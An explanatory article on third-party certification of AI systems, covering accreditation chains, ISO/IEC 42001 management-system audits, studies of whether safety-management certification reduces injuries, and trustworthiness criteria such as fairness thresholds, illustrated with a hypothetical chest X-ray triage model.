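# Third-party certification of AI systems: management systems, trustworthiness criteria and component tests

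## What a certificate states and who issues it

In third-party certification of artificial intelligence (AI), an independent body assesses an AI system, a part of one, or the organisation behind it, and states in writing that what it assessed meets a set of requirements. Certification is much older than AI. Its vocabulary grew out of the certification of manufactured goods, and certifiers have since extended it to services, people's qualifications and company management. Buyers of AI, like buyers of boilers, use certificates because they have to rely on something they cannot easily check.

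A hypothetical hospital wants help with its chest X-rays. Some of the images show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which can become an emergency within minutes, but an image may wait hours for a radiologist. The hospital buys software that examines each X-ray as it arrives. The software contains a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from many example images rather than from rules written by a programmer. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and when the score passes a threshold, the rest of the software moves the image to the top of the radiologist's list. The hospital has never seen the maker's development records and has no laboratory of its own, so it asks the maker for a certificate.

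### The four parts

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements by testing, inspection, audit or other means. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee responsible for the field's vocabulary defines certification as third-party attestation in ISO/IEC 17000, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2020) publishes as a national standard. This means that an independent body issues a statement, based on a decision, that an object meets specified requirements. A certificate therefore has four parts: an object, a set of requirements, an assessment and an independent body's statement.

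The object of assessment is what the certificate is about. The committee allows almost anything, including products, processes, services, designs, data, claims, persons and organisations. For the hospital there are at least three candidates: the maker's way of working, the software as a whole and the trained model alone.

The assessor needs stated requirements before the assessment begins. These can be general (the organisation assesses the risks of its AI) or specific (the model finds at least 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs).

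The assessor first selects a sample, because nobody can read every record or test the system on every possible image. The assessor then establishes the facts. An auditor gathers information and evaluates it against the requirements; an inspector examines the object, sometimes relying on professional judgement; a tester measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. Finally, the certifier reviews whether the evidence is adequate and decides whether to issue a certificate.

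A certificate's statement has a scope, the range of things it covers, which should be read separately from its object, the thing being certified. Suprema, a South Korean maker of door-access equipment that recognises faces and fingerprints, obtained a certificate in July 2026 whose scope names two product series and a software platform. But according to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026), the auditors examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. The object was therefore Suprema's management of AI, and the product names indicate where that management applies.

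A scheme is the set of rules that describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and lays down the assessment method. A government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself can own a scheme, so two certificates with nearly the same wording may rest on quite different rules. ISO's committee cautions that the statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

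### Declarations, customer audits, standards and scores

A declaration is a statement by the first party, meaning the provider of the object being assessed. A software maker issues one when it tests its own software and publishes a signed statement that the software meets a standard. If the maker hires a consultant, the consultant's work still counts as the maker's own as long as the consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under its control.

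The hospital might instead send its own staff to review the maker's records. It would then be a second party, because it has a user's interest in the software. In SIST's text, second parties also include consumer organisations and regulators who protect the public. The statement that ends a second-party assessment has no special name, and perhaps none is needed, because a satisfied customer can simply buy the product.

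Only a third party can certify, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* makes a simpler distinction between assessors who are independent of everyone with an interest in the outcome and assessors who are not. Neither definition mentions money, so a provider can pay its certifier without making it a first party, although the payment gives the certifier an incentive to please the provider.

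*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between standards, regulations and certification. Standards give organisations guidance on managing their AI systems and a set of common terms, but are not in themselves legally binding. Regulations are rules that a government or regulator can enforce. Certification is a generally optional service in which a third party checks an AI system against a set of criteria. Regulators may use standards and certificates as tools, but a company can follow a standard without being certified, and can hold a certificate that no law requires. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates. Its *Conformity assessment* page refers applicants to external certification bodies, so "ISO certified" means certified by another organisation against an ISO standard.

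Benchmark scores are the most common measure of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items on which developers compare their models. Say the maker reports that its model found 93 of the 100 collapsed lungs in a public set of X-rays. This is testing as ISO's committee defines it, because it measures an object by a fixed procedure. A certificate would also need a requirement (such as a minimum score for a specified group of patients), a decision on whether the model meets it, and a body independent of the maker to stand behind that decision. The score may be very informative without these, but it can become evidence for a certificate only once somebody supplies them.

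### From accreditation body to client

An independent certifier may still be incompetent, and accreditation is the usual safeguard. *Accreditation*, a page in the documentation of the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, gives the ISO definition: a third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body has shown its competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities. An accreditation body therefore checks the bodies that certify products or companies. The term is narrower in EU law, where only a national accreditation body can grant accreditation.

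*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, sets out the whole chain from accreditation body to client in five levels. The accreditation body must meet ISO/IEC 17011 (level 1). It examines would-be certifiers and laboratories for the activity they want to offer, such as testing, inspection or certification (level 2). They must meet the general standard for that activity (level 3) and any extra rules for the sector or subject (level 4). Level 5 covers the requirements that the client's product, service or management system must meet.

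Three of the general standards matter most for AI:

- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems, and contains requirements for their competence, consistency and impartiality, as ISO/IEC (2015) summarise it.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services, with similar requirements, according to DIN, the German standards institute.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs the competence of laboratories that test and calibrate.

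DIN (2026) opened the final draft of a new edition of the standard for product certifiers to public comment until 28 October 2026.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), for example, assessed the certification body BSI against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and accredited it to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. BSI can now audit a software company and issue a certificate that refers to UKAS's accreditation. In the five-level scheme, level 1 applies to UKAS, levels 3 and 4 to BSI, and level 5 to the software company. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a level 4 document, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

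A certifier can hold accreditations from several bodies. BSI already had one from the Dutch accreditation body when it announced another from UKAS, the British body, in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). BSI (2026) reports that an American one followed in March 2026. Each accreditation covers a specific activity. BSI's UKAS accreditation for AI management systems does not cover certifying the accuracy of an X-ray model, so a careful buyer checks what an accreditation covers as well as whether there is one.

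National accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations so that a hospital in one country can rely on a certifier accredited in another. Until the end of 2025 they did this through two international arrangements, one for laboratories and inspection and the other for certification. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, a single organisation, Global ACI, replaced these with one arrangement on 1 January 2026 and includes accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries.

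Under ISO's definition, a third party can assess a company and issue a certificate even if no accreditation body has examined that third party. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, but UKAS did not accredit its first certifier for it, BSI, until roughly two years later. Before then, no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could carry UKAS's backing.

### Three things to certify

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, published a proposal for what a certifier of AI should assess. *Certification of Machine Learning Applications in the Context of Trustworthy AI* (Levene and Wooldridge, 2023) argues that a certifier should assess conformity to AI standards and to the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and should also be able to test and evaluate a system's components. The paper tries out the principles of trustworthy AI on ChatGPT, which was then a few months old.

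Adel and colleagues, with Levene among them, restated the proposal a year later as three dimensions. A certifier would assess an AI system:

1. against standards for the management of AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001;
2. against criteria for the trustworthiness of the system; "and/or"
3. by conformity testing and evaluation of its AI components.

They sort the qualities behind the trustworthiness criteria into three groups. Technical qualities include reliability, robustness and security, while social qualities include fairness, transparency and accountability. The third group falls between these and depends on how people and the technology interact. It includes explainability, privacy and freedom from bias. They also want testers to consider the people who use a system, since ordinary performance measures miss how users interact with it. For the X-ray software, that would mean observing what radiologists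 do with a flag as well as counting correct flags.

Component testing fits the work of a measurement institute. Adel and colleagues treat a trained model as something like a measuring instrument, and they insist that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. On that view, a certifier who has read the maker's procedures and fairness policy still lacks the measured result, with a margin of error, that an instrument-maker would expect.

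The "and/or" is ambiguous. Under the 2023 wording, certifiers should be able to test components, while the 2024 wording can be read as making the tests an alternative to the other two. Neither version specifies whether a system must pass on all three counts to qualify for a certificate. The three are also hard to treat as dimensions of one certification, because a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, which may have dozens of AI systems or be about to replace the one the hospital bought. It seems clearer to speak of three certificates, each with a different object. The accreditation rules support this, because they place the work under different standards.

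The X-ray software could carry all three. They might read as follows:

- "The maker operates a management system for developing and supplying AI imaging software that meets ISO/IEC 42001."
- "Version 3.2 of the chest X-ray software meets the scheme's criteria for reliability, fairness and transparency when a hospital uses it as instructed on X-rays of adults."
- "In the specified test, on X-rays of adults from the described population, the trained model in version 3.2 found at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged at most 10 per cent of the other images."

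The sentences are about a company, then a product, then a model. The tense also changes, because a test happens on a particular date. Two of the sentences give a version number, which ties them to a configuration, meaning the exact model version, settings and surrounding software that the assessor examined.

| Object | Requirements | Assessment | General standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
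| The maker's management system | A management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit of policies, roles, processes and records | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| The X-ray software as a system | Trustworthiness criteria in a scheme | Examination of documents and design, with tests where the scheme asks for them | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| The trained model | A performance specification | Test on a sample of X-rays | ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratory, ISO/IEC 17065 for the certifier |

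The row for the model has two standards because a laboratory normally issues a test report. The laboratory may add an opinion on whether the results meet a requirement, but a certification body must still review the results and decide whether to issue a certificate.

Subtle Medical, which makes AI software to improve medical scans, already has a management certificate of this kind, issued to ISO/IEC 42001. Ronny Elor, its head of quality engineering, recalled that much of the company's system already met the criteria when preparations began, thanks to earlier work for the US medical regulator.

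A certificate could also cover a hospital's use of AI. In December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched a programme for radiology facilities that use AI, described in Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The college calls it accreditation, the usual term in American medicine when an outside body approves a hospital or department. ISO's committee reserves that word for approval of the bodies that carry out such assessments. In ISO's vocabulary, an independent statement about a radiology department would be a certificate, and it would cover how the hospital uses its software, regardless of who made it.

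## Certifying the organisation's management system

The first of the hospital's three possible certificates covers the management system of the company that makes the X-ray software, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records the company uses to pursue its objectives. Certifiers have audited such systems for decades, against ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an equivalent standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the hospital could apply for a certificate too.

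### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO and IEC use the same clause numbers and titles in their other management standards, so a company with an ISO 9001 system can extend it to AI instead of building a second one.

| Clause | What the company must do | What the X-ray company might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, who has an interest in its AI, and the boundaries of the system | A document limiting the system to chest-imaging software |
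| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the job description of the person who reports on it |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives | A risk register, an impact assessment, a statement of applicability |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records of the people who label X-rays |
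| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | The release file for version 3.2 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, hold management reviews | Monthly counts of errors that hospitals report, and minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | The file on one fault, from complaint to remedy |

Most of this is not specific to AI and could also apply to a manufacturer. The AI-specific parts are mainly in clause 6 and Annex A, which lists reference controls.

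Under clause 6, the company first writes down its risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies the risks that could affect its AI objectives. For each risk, it judges how serious the consequences would be for the company, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria. The method must be consistent enough that repeat assessments give comparable results.

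Suppose most of the X-rays in the training data came from fixed machines. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. Those images look different, and the model may miss more collapsed lungs on them. The company rates the harm as severe and the likelihood as moderate, which is unacceptable under its criteria, so it has to treat the risk. It decides to collect portable X-rays, test the model on them separately and warn hospitals in the meantime. Each of these is a control, which ISO/IEC define as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, though they note that it may not always have its intended effect. Managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

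For the AI system impact assessment, the company has to work out what the software's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. When the X-ray software moves one image up the radiologist's list, others move down. A patient whose collapsed lung the model missed may therefore wait longer than before the hospital bought the software, and checking only the flagged images would not reveal this. A hospital might also use the software on children, although the company developed it for adults. The consultancy Advisera explains in *ISO 42001 Requirements* that the company should use such findings to improve its risk management.

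Annex A lists controls that the company must compare with its own, to check that it has not forgotten any. The company does not have to adopt them all, and it may add others. Mohandas, writing for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. An online index of the standard, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, gives the nine subjects: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties.

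The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A company can leave a control out because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no external rule demands it. The X-ray company might justify excluding the controls on third parties by saying that it builds everything itself. An auditor would reject that justification after learning that the engineers started from a publicly available model and that an outside firm labelled the images. Two companies can thus hold the same certificate with rather different controls, and a buyer who wants to know which ones a company uses can ask for the statement. The standard requires the company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it has some room to refuse.

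The company also sets its own objectives and decides which risks are acceptable. Suppose it requires its model to find at least 80 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and the model finds 84 in testing. An auditor can object if that target contradicts the company's impact assessment, or if nobody can explain where it came from. The auditor cannot object that 84 falls short of the standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum detection rate. ISO/IEC state that they avoid specific guidance on management processes and expect companies to draw on other standards and their own experience.

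### The X-ray company's audit

The company first proposes a scope, "the design, development and supply of AI software for chest imaging". This scope leaves out a small research team building a program to draft radiology reports. The exclusion is legitimate because, when a management system covers only part of a larger body, "organisation" in ISO/IEC 42001 means that part and "top management" means the people who direct it. The head of a division can therefore meet the leadership requirements even if the group's chief executive has not read the policy.

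Under ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, the certification body must ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the X-ray company refuses to show patients' images, the certification body has to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can, the auditors may certify the company without seeing any images. Otherwise, the audit does not take place until the two sides agree on access.

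ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 by reading its main documents: the scope, the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit results. A gap found at this stage usually delays the company by some weeks.

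In stage 2 the auditors visit the company, partly by video link if the plan allows, and check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview staff and follow individual records through the company. An auditor might pick the release of version 3.2 and ask for the request that started it, the updated risk assessment, the test plan, the test report, the approval, and evidence that the approver was qualified. In the test report, the model found 93 of 100 collapsed lungs. The auditor checks that the company's procedure called for this test, that the result met the company's target, and that the approval came before the release.

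The auditor never runs the model on fresh X-rays. If the company had tested the model on images that it had also used for training, the 93 would be very weak evidence of how the model performs on new images. A good auditor would ask how the engineers kept the two sets apart, but the answer would come from another document or interview. ISO/IEC 42001 does require measurement. Clause 9 covers monitoring and evaluation, and "performance" in the standard includes the results of using AI systems as well as managing them. However, the company does the measuring, and nobody outside it has to repeat the work.

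Auditors also read only a sample of the records. Suppose a company made 400 changes to its software in a year, and 20 of them lack a required approval. An auditor who picks 20 of the 400 records at random has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. Experienced auditors improve their chances of finding faults by choosing records that look risky, such as changes made just before a deadline. Even so, a clean report means only that the auditors found no failure in what they examined. *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (iomtoday.co.im, 2026) reports that the technology group Dynascale came through a combined audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 with no nonconformities. That is a good result, but a few approvals could still have been missing from records the auditors did not read.

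A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. For example, one missing training record would be minor, but having no impact assessment for the X-ray software would be major. Before issuing the certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. People who took no part in the audit then review the report and decide whether to grant certification.

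The certificate runs for three years. The certification body carries out surveillance audits at least once a calendar year, each covering a sample of the management system. A recertification audit covers the whole system again before the three years are up. Between these scheduled audits, the certification body can carry out special audits, for instance after a complaint, and it can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate. The X-ray company may release versions 3.3 and 3.4 during this time. The certificate stays valid as long as the company follows its own procedure for changes, even if no auditor has seen a record of either version.

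### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An auditor who knows management systems but not machine learning would struggle to ask about training and test images. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs education or training equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI systems. Each must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have experience of auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three complete audits within five years.

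One year of AI-related work is little experience for judging how a company develops a medical model, but the rules for the team partly compensate. Together, its members must cover the client's technical area, which ISO/IEC describe by the type of AI, its application, or both. For the X-ray company, that would be image recognition in healthcare. The team must also know all the controls in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. If a hospital had complained about a missed collapsed lung, the auditors should be able to trace the complaint back to, for example, a change made without the test on portable X-rays.

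An audit team's leader needs experience from audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such supervisors existed in 2025. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, participation in three information-security audits can replace participation in three AI audits. Some current teams may therefore have leaders whose experience is mostly in information security.

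Audit time limits how many records the audit team can examine. ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on calculating this time and another with worked examples, so a certification body cannot offer a client fewer days just to win the contract. The person who determines the time must know the client's sector, basic AI concepts and the laws that apply to AI. Certification bodies may use individual outside auditors and experts, but may not outsource an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another organisation.

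The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The insurance rules also distinguish certifying a management system from certifying a product. A certification body needs cover in case it does its job badly, and ISO/IEC specify that this "is not product liability". They do allow a product certifier to reuse a management system certificate within a product scheme, to avoid repeating work. The X-ray company's certificate could then supply part of the evidence about its software, and the product certifier would have to assess the rest.

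### The certificates of AWS, Anthropic and Suprema

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes what is certified as the "AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services", so the certificate does not certify that Textract reads text from scanned documents accurately or that Transcribe accurately turns speech into text.

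Bedrock illustrates the difference, because customers use it to access models from several companies. AWS can manage the platform carefully while a model on it answers badly. AWS also warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", although its certificate may make their own easier to obtain. If the X-ray company ran its software on Bedrock, it would still need its own audit, and a buyer should not accept the AWS certificate in its place.

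Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the American body ANAB, issued AWS's certificate. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. AWS first obtained the certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 set minimum qualifications for auditors.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in January 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* calls this the first ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but this cannot be right because AWS had announced its own two months earlier. The certificate's scope matters more than its date. An AI developer trains models, tests them, decides when to release them and runs the service that customers use. A certificate covering only the management of that service would be useful, but it would give no assurance about decisions made during training. A buyer therefore needs the scope statement to find out which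 of these activities the auditors examined. Neither this certificate nor the one for Bedrock measures how often Claude answers correctly.

The labelling rule in ISO/IEC 42006 matters for Suprema, which makes door-access equipment, because the scope of its certificate mentions products. Suprema can advertise that its management system is certified, but the certificate does not allow it to put a certification label on a face-recognition terminal.

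A certificate's scope can also be much narrower than the whole company. In September 2026 Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), an American maker of software for customer-loyalty programmes, announced that BSI had certified the management system for its portfolio of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Any AI that the firm uses outside that portfolio, for example to screen job applicants, would fall outside the scope.

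The best count of certificates comes from ISO's yearly survey, which first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. That edition counts valid certificates from accredited certification bodies as of 31 December 2025. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, 739,390 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 599,532 for the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001. That leaves about 330,000 for all the other standards combined, including ISO/IEC 42001. IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* has figures that change monthly, but its database does not include every certification body, so it is better for following trends than for finding totals.

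### From good management to good software

The hospital does not want a well-managed supplier for its own sake. It wants software that finds collapsed lungs. The case for taking the company's certificate as evidence of that runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditors correctly judged that the company's management system met ISO/IEC 42001.
2. The staff go on following the system between audits.
3. By following it, they find and correct faults that they would otherwise have missed.
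4. The corrections improve what the hospital cares about, namely how many collapsed lungs the software finds and how often it raises a false alarm.
5. The version that the hospital buys comes from the part of the company within the scope.

So a company is more likely to produce good software with a management system than without one. This is a claim about probability, so a few bad products from certified companies would not disprove it.

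The scope statement determines whether the certificate covers the hospital's version. The rules on competence and audit time support the claim that the auditors judged correctly, though they checked only a sample. It is harder to know what the staff do in the eleven months when no auditor is there. Internal audits and yearly surveillance give them a reason to follow the procedures, but a company can also put its records in order the week before the visit.

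Procedures could plausibly lead to corrections. Somebody filling in a risk assessment has to ask which patients the training images left out, and may think of portable machines for the first time. Outside auditors may also notice what insiders overlook. Kate Field, then responsible for health and safety at BSI, argued in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* that the value lies in this process and not in the certificate. But if engineers spend two weeks updating a risk register, they have less time to test the model.

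Whether corrections lead to better detection depends on what the company set out to improve. If its main objective is to reduce complaints from radiologists, it may raise the model's threshold, which cuts false alarms but misses more collapsed lungs. Its records would show steady improvement against the objective. An auditor could point to a conflict with the impact assessment if the assessment had considered missed cases.

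### Evidence from older standards

Whether the whole chain holds is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it under older standards. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, because injuries can be counted and governments record them. OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, required companies to manage safety through policies, risk assessments and audits, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI, but it set no limit on the number of injuries.

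Careful employers may be more likely to apply for certification, an effect researchers call selection, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would mislead. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate selection from the effect of certification. They linked certification data for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They did find selection, as workplaces that went on to seek certification had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

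To estimate the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had a similar estimated probability of becoming certified. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose certified workplaces go from 10 injuries a year to 7, while their matches go from 10 to 9. The estimated effect is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2, or two fewer injuries a year. The method subtracts the drop of one injury that both groups share, since something other than certification must have caused it. Using the real data, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

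This is respectable evidence for the argument, but some of its users have slightly overstated it. BSI, which sells certification, wrote that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit. The study used roughly 300 certified workplaces. Matching accounts for differences that the researchers could observe, and comparing changes removes differences that stay constant. Neither removes a cause that occurs at the same time as certification. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for certification and also replace the old machines, and the method would count any benefit from the new machines as an effect of certification.

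*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a larger group in Denmark. The study used national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14 per cent lower risk of severe accidents (rate ratio 0.86, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, the ratio was 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97). The gap therefore existed before certification and hardly changed afterwards. The researchers also found no reduction when they counted all reportable accidents instead of only severe ones.

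Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Workplaces that were already safer may have chosen to apply, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the certificate. The second explanation would count in favour of the standard, since a company has to set up its management system before anybody can audit it. Their data do not show which is correct.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since they count different things. An employer that adopts a safety standard may also record minor injuries more diligently, which would hide some of the improvement. The setting also differs, because EU law already requires Danish employers to assess risks at work, so a standard may add less there. If this is the reason, it matters for the X-ray company, because medical regulators already require much of the same discipline from makers of medical software,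 as Subtle Medical's experience suggests.

The effects of adopting a management standard may also depend on the kind of work. Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, studied Spanish firms from 2006 to 2009 and found that the effects varied by sector and were larger where the work was systematic and the knowledge behind it was written down. Some AI work fits that description, such as running the same tests before every release, but deciding what a new model might get wrong fits it much less well.

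Reviewers of research on ISO 14001 and other environmental and quality standards trust studies based on independent records more than studies that ask certified companies how much they have improved. Managers who have just spent a year obtaining a certificate are not the best judges of whether it was worthwhile, so surveys of companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will have the same weakness.

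Selection can benefit a hospital choosing between suppliers. If careful companies are the ones that apply for certification, the certificate helps the hospital identify them, even if the audit changed nothing. In both the American and the Danish data, certified workplaces were safer on average. A government that wants to make certification compulsory would lose this benefit, because a certificate that every company must have no longer distinguishes the careful ones. Only the effect of the management system would remain, so the Danish result should worry such a government much more than the hospital.

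Comparable evidence on AI does not yet exist and will take time to gather. A three-year follow-up like the one in Denmark, applied to a certificate from November 2024, could not finish before November 2027. Researchers would also need outcomes to count, and although authorities register serious accidents at work, no register records each collapsed lung that a program failed to flag. Until such evidence exists, it seems reasonable to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a modest point in a supplier's favour, based on the safety studies. It is a weak guide to any single product, because with an average difference of 14 per cent, many certified workplaces could still be more dangerous than their uncertified neighbours. If all the suppliers on the hospital's shortlist hold the certificate, it cannot help the hospital choose the software that finds the most collapsed lungs.

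## Certifying a system against trustworthiness criteria

A certificate that the software itself, version 3.2, meets a scheme's trustworthiness criteria, such as those for fairness, would come closer to what the hospital wants to know. Before an assessor can check for fairness, somebody has to define it as a statement that is either true or false of version 3.2. People who agree that software should be fair often disagree about what that statement should be.

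### From a value to a judgement

The translation starts with a quality and goes on to a risk, a criterion, a form of evidence, a threshold and finally a judgement.

Fairness here means that the software puts nobody at an unjustified disadvantage. For software that sorts X-rays, the most likely disadvantage is a longer wait. Suppose 70 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the training images were men's. The model would have been trained on fewer examples from women, so it might miss more of their collapsed lungs. A woman could therefore wait longer than a man with the same condition.

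A criterion to rule this out might be that the software finds collapsed lungs about as often in women as in men. To check it, a tester calculates the detection rate, which is the share of collapsed lungs that the software flags, for each sex. "About as often" needs a threshold, say a gap of at most five percentage points. Because that figure is a choice, the maker should be able to explain why it is tolerable to miss up to 50 more cases among 1,000 women with a collapsed lung than among 1,000 such men.

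In the test, the software detects 92 per cent of the men's collapsed lungs and 84 per cent of the women's. It fails because of the eight-point gap. The maker could retrain the model with more X-rays of women, but it could also pass by degrading the model until it detects 84 per cent in both sexes. A sensible scheme therefore also sets a minimum detection rate for each group, such as 90 per cent. The sample must include enough women with collapsed lungs, because a gap among a few dozen patients may be due to chance.

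Some criteria have no metric. One might require the maker to be able to discover and correct disadvantages that it did not foresee. The evidence for this consists of documents, such as a procedure for handling hospitals' complaints and the record of a past correction, and the assessor has to judge without a number whether they are good enough. Other qualities go through the same steps:

| Step | Reliability | Transparency |
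|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model misses collapsed lungs on images from portable machines | A radiologist cannot tell why the software flagged an image |
| Criterion | The model also works on portable X-rays | The software marks the part of the image that led to the flag, and radiologists find this useful |
| Evidence | A test on portable X-rays | A description of the method, screenshots, radiologists' ratings |
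| Threshold | Detection rate of at least 90 per cent | At least eight of ten radiologists call the marking useful |
| Judgement | Met, at 91 per cent | Not met: seven call it useful and three call it misleading |

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set out a detailed method for taking these steps. It is the English edition of an assessment catalogue that Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems first published in 2021. Developers can use it to document their systems and assessors can use it to examine them. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, which for the X-ray software raise questions like these:

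- **Fairness:** Do some groups of patients wait longer without good reason?
- **Autonomy and control:** Can radiologists overrule the software or switch it off?
- **Transparency:** Can radiologists understand a flag, and can experts reproduce it?
- **Reliability:** Does the model find collapsed lungs, including on poor images, and does it indicate when it is uncertain?
- **Safety and security:** What happens if the software fails or somebody tampers with it?
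- **Data protection:** Could anyone recover patients' data from the model?

Each dimension is first given a low, medium or high "protection requirement", based on the damage that a failure in it could do. The assessor can skip a dimension with a low requirement, so a program that predicts machine failures in a factory may need no fairness assessment. The requirement for reliability can never be low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if wrong outputs did no harm, a program that produced random outputs could replace the AI.

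For fairness, they class decisions on the type of medical treatment as high. High also seems the better answer for the X-ray company, because the order of its list determines who waits. The company might argue for medium, since its software only reorders the list and a radiologist still looks at every image. Either way, it has to justify its choice in writing.

Each dimension splits into risk areas. Fairness has two, one for unfairness that the model learns during development and another for unfairness that arises later, for instance when the model learns from new data or the law changes. For the first area, the company identifies groups that the software might disadvantage, starting with those that German equal-treatment law protects. It then writes down which differences in treatment are justified. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, an insurer may have good reason to charge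 by age but should not charge by gender.

Next the company chooses a formal definition of fairness and a metric. The catalogue lists 19 definitions, and a company that uses none of them has to explain why. The company also sets a target range for the metric. Poretschkin and colleagues prescribe no thresholds because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Their example is machine translation, which is commonly scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the output matches a human translation. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

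The X-ray company therefore sets its own limit on the performance gap between women and men, as it sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001. But the catalogue requires it to show that the limit suits the system's use, and the assessor evaluates whether the argument is plausible and appropriate. A ten-point gap in detecting collapsed lungs, for example, would be hard to defend.

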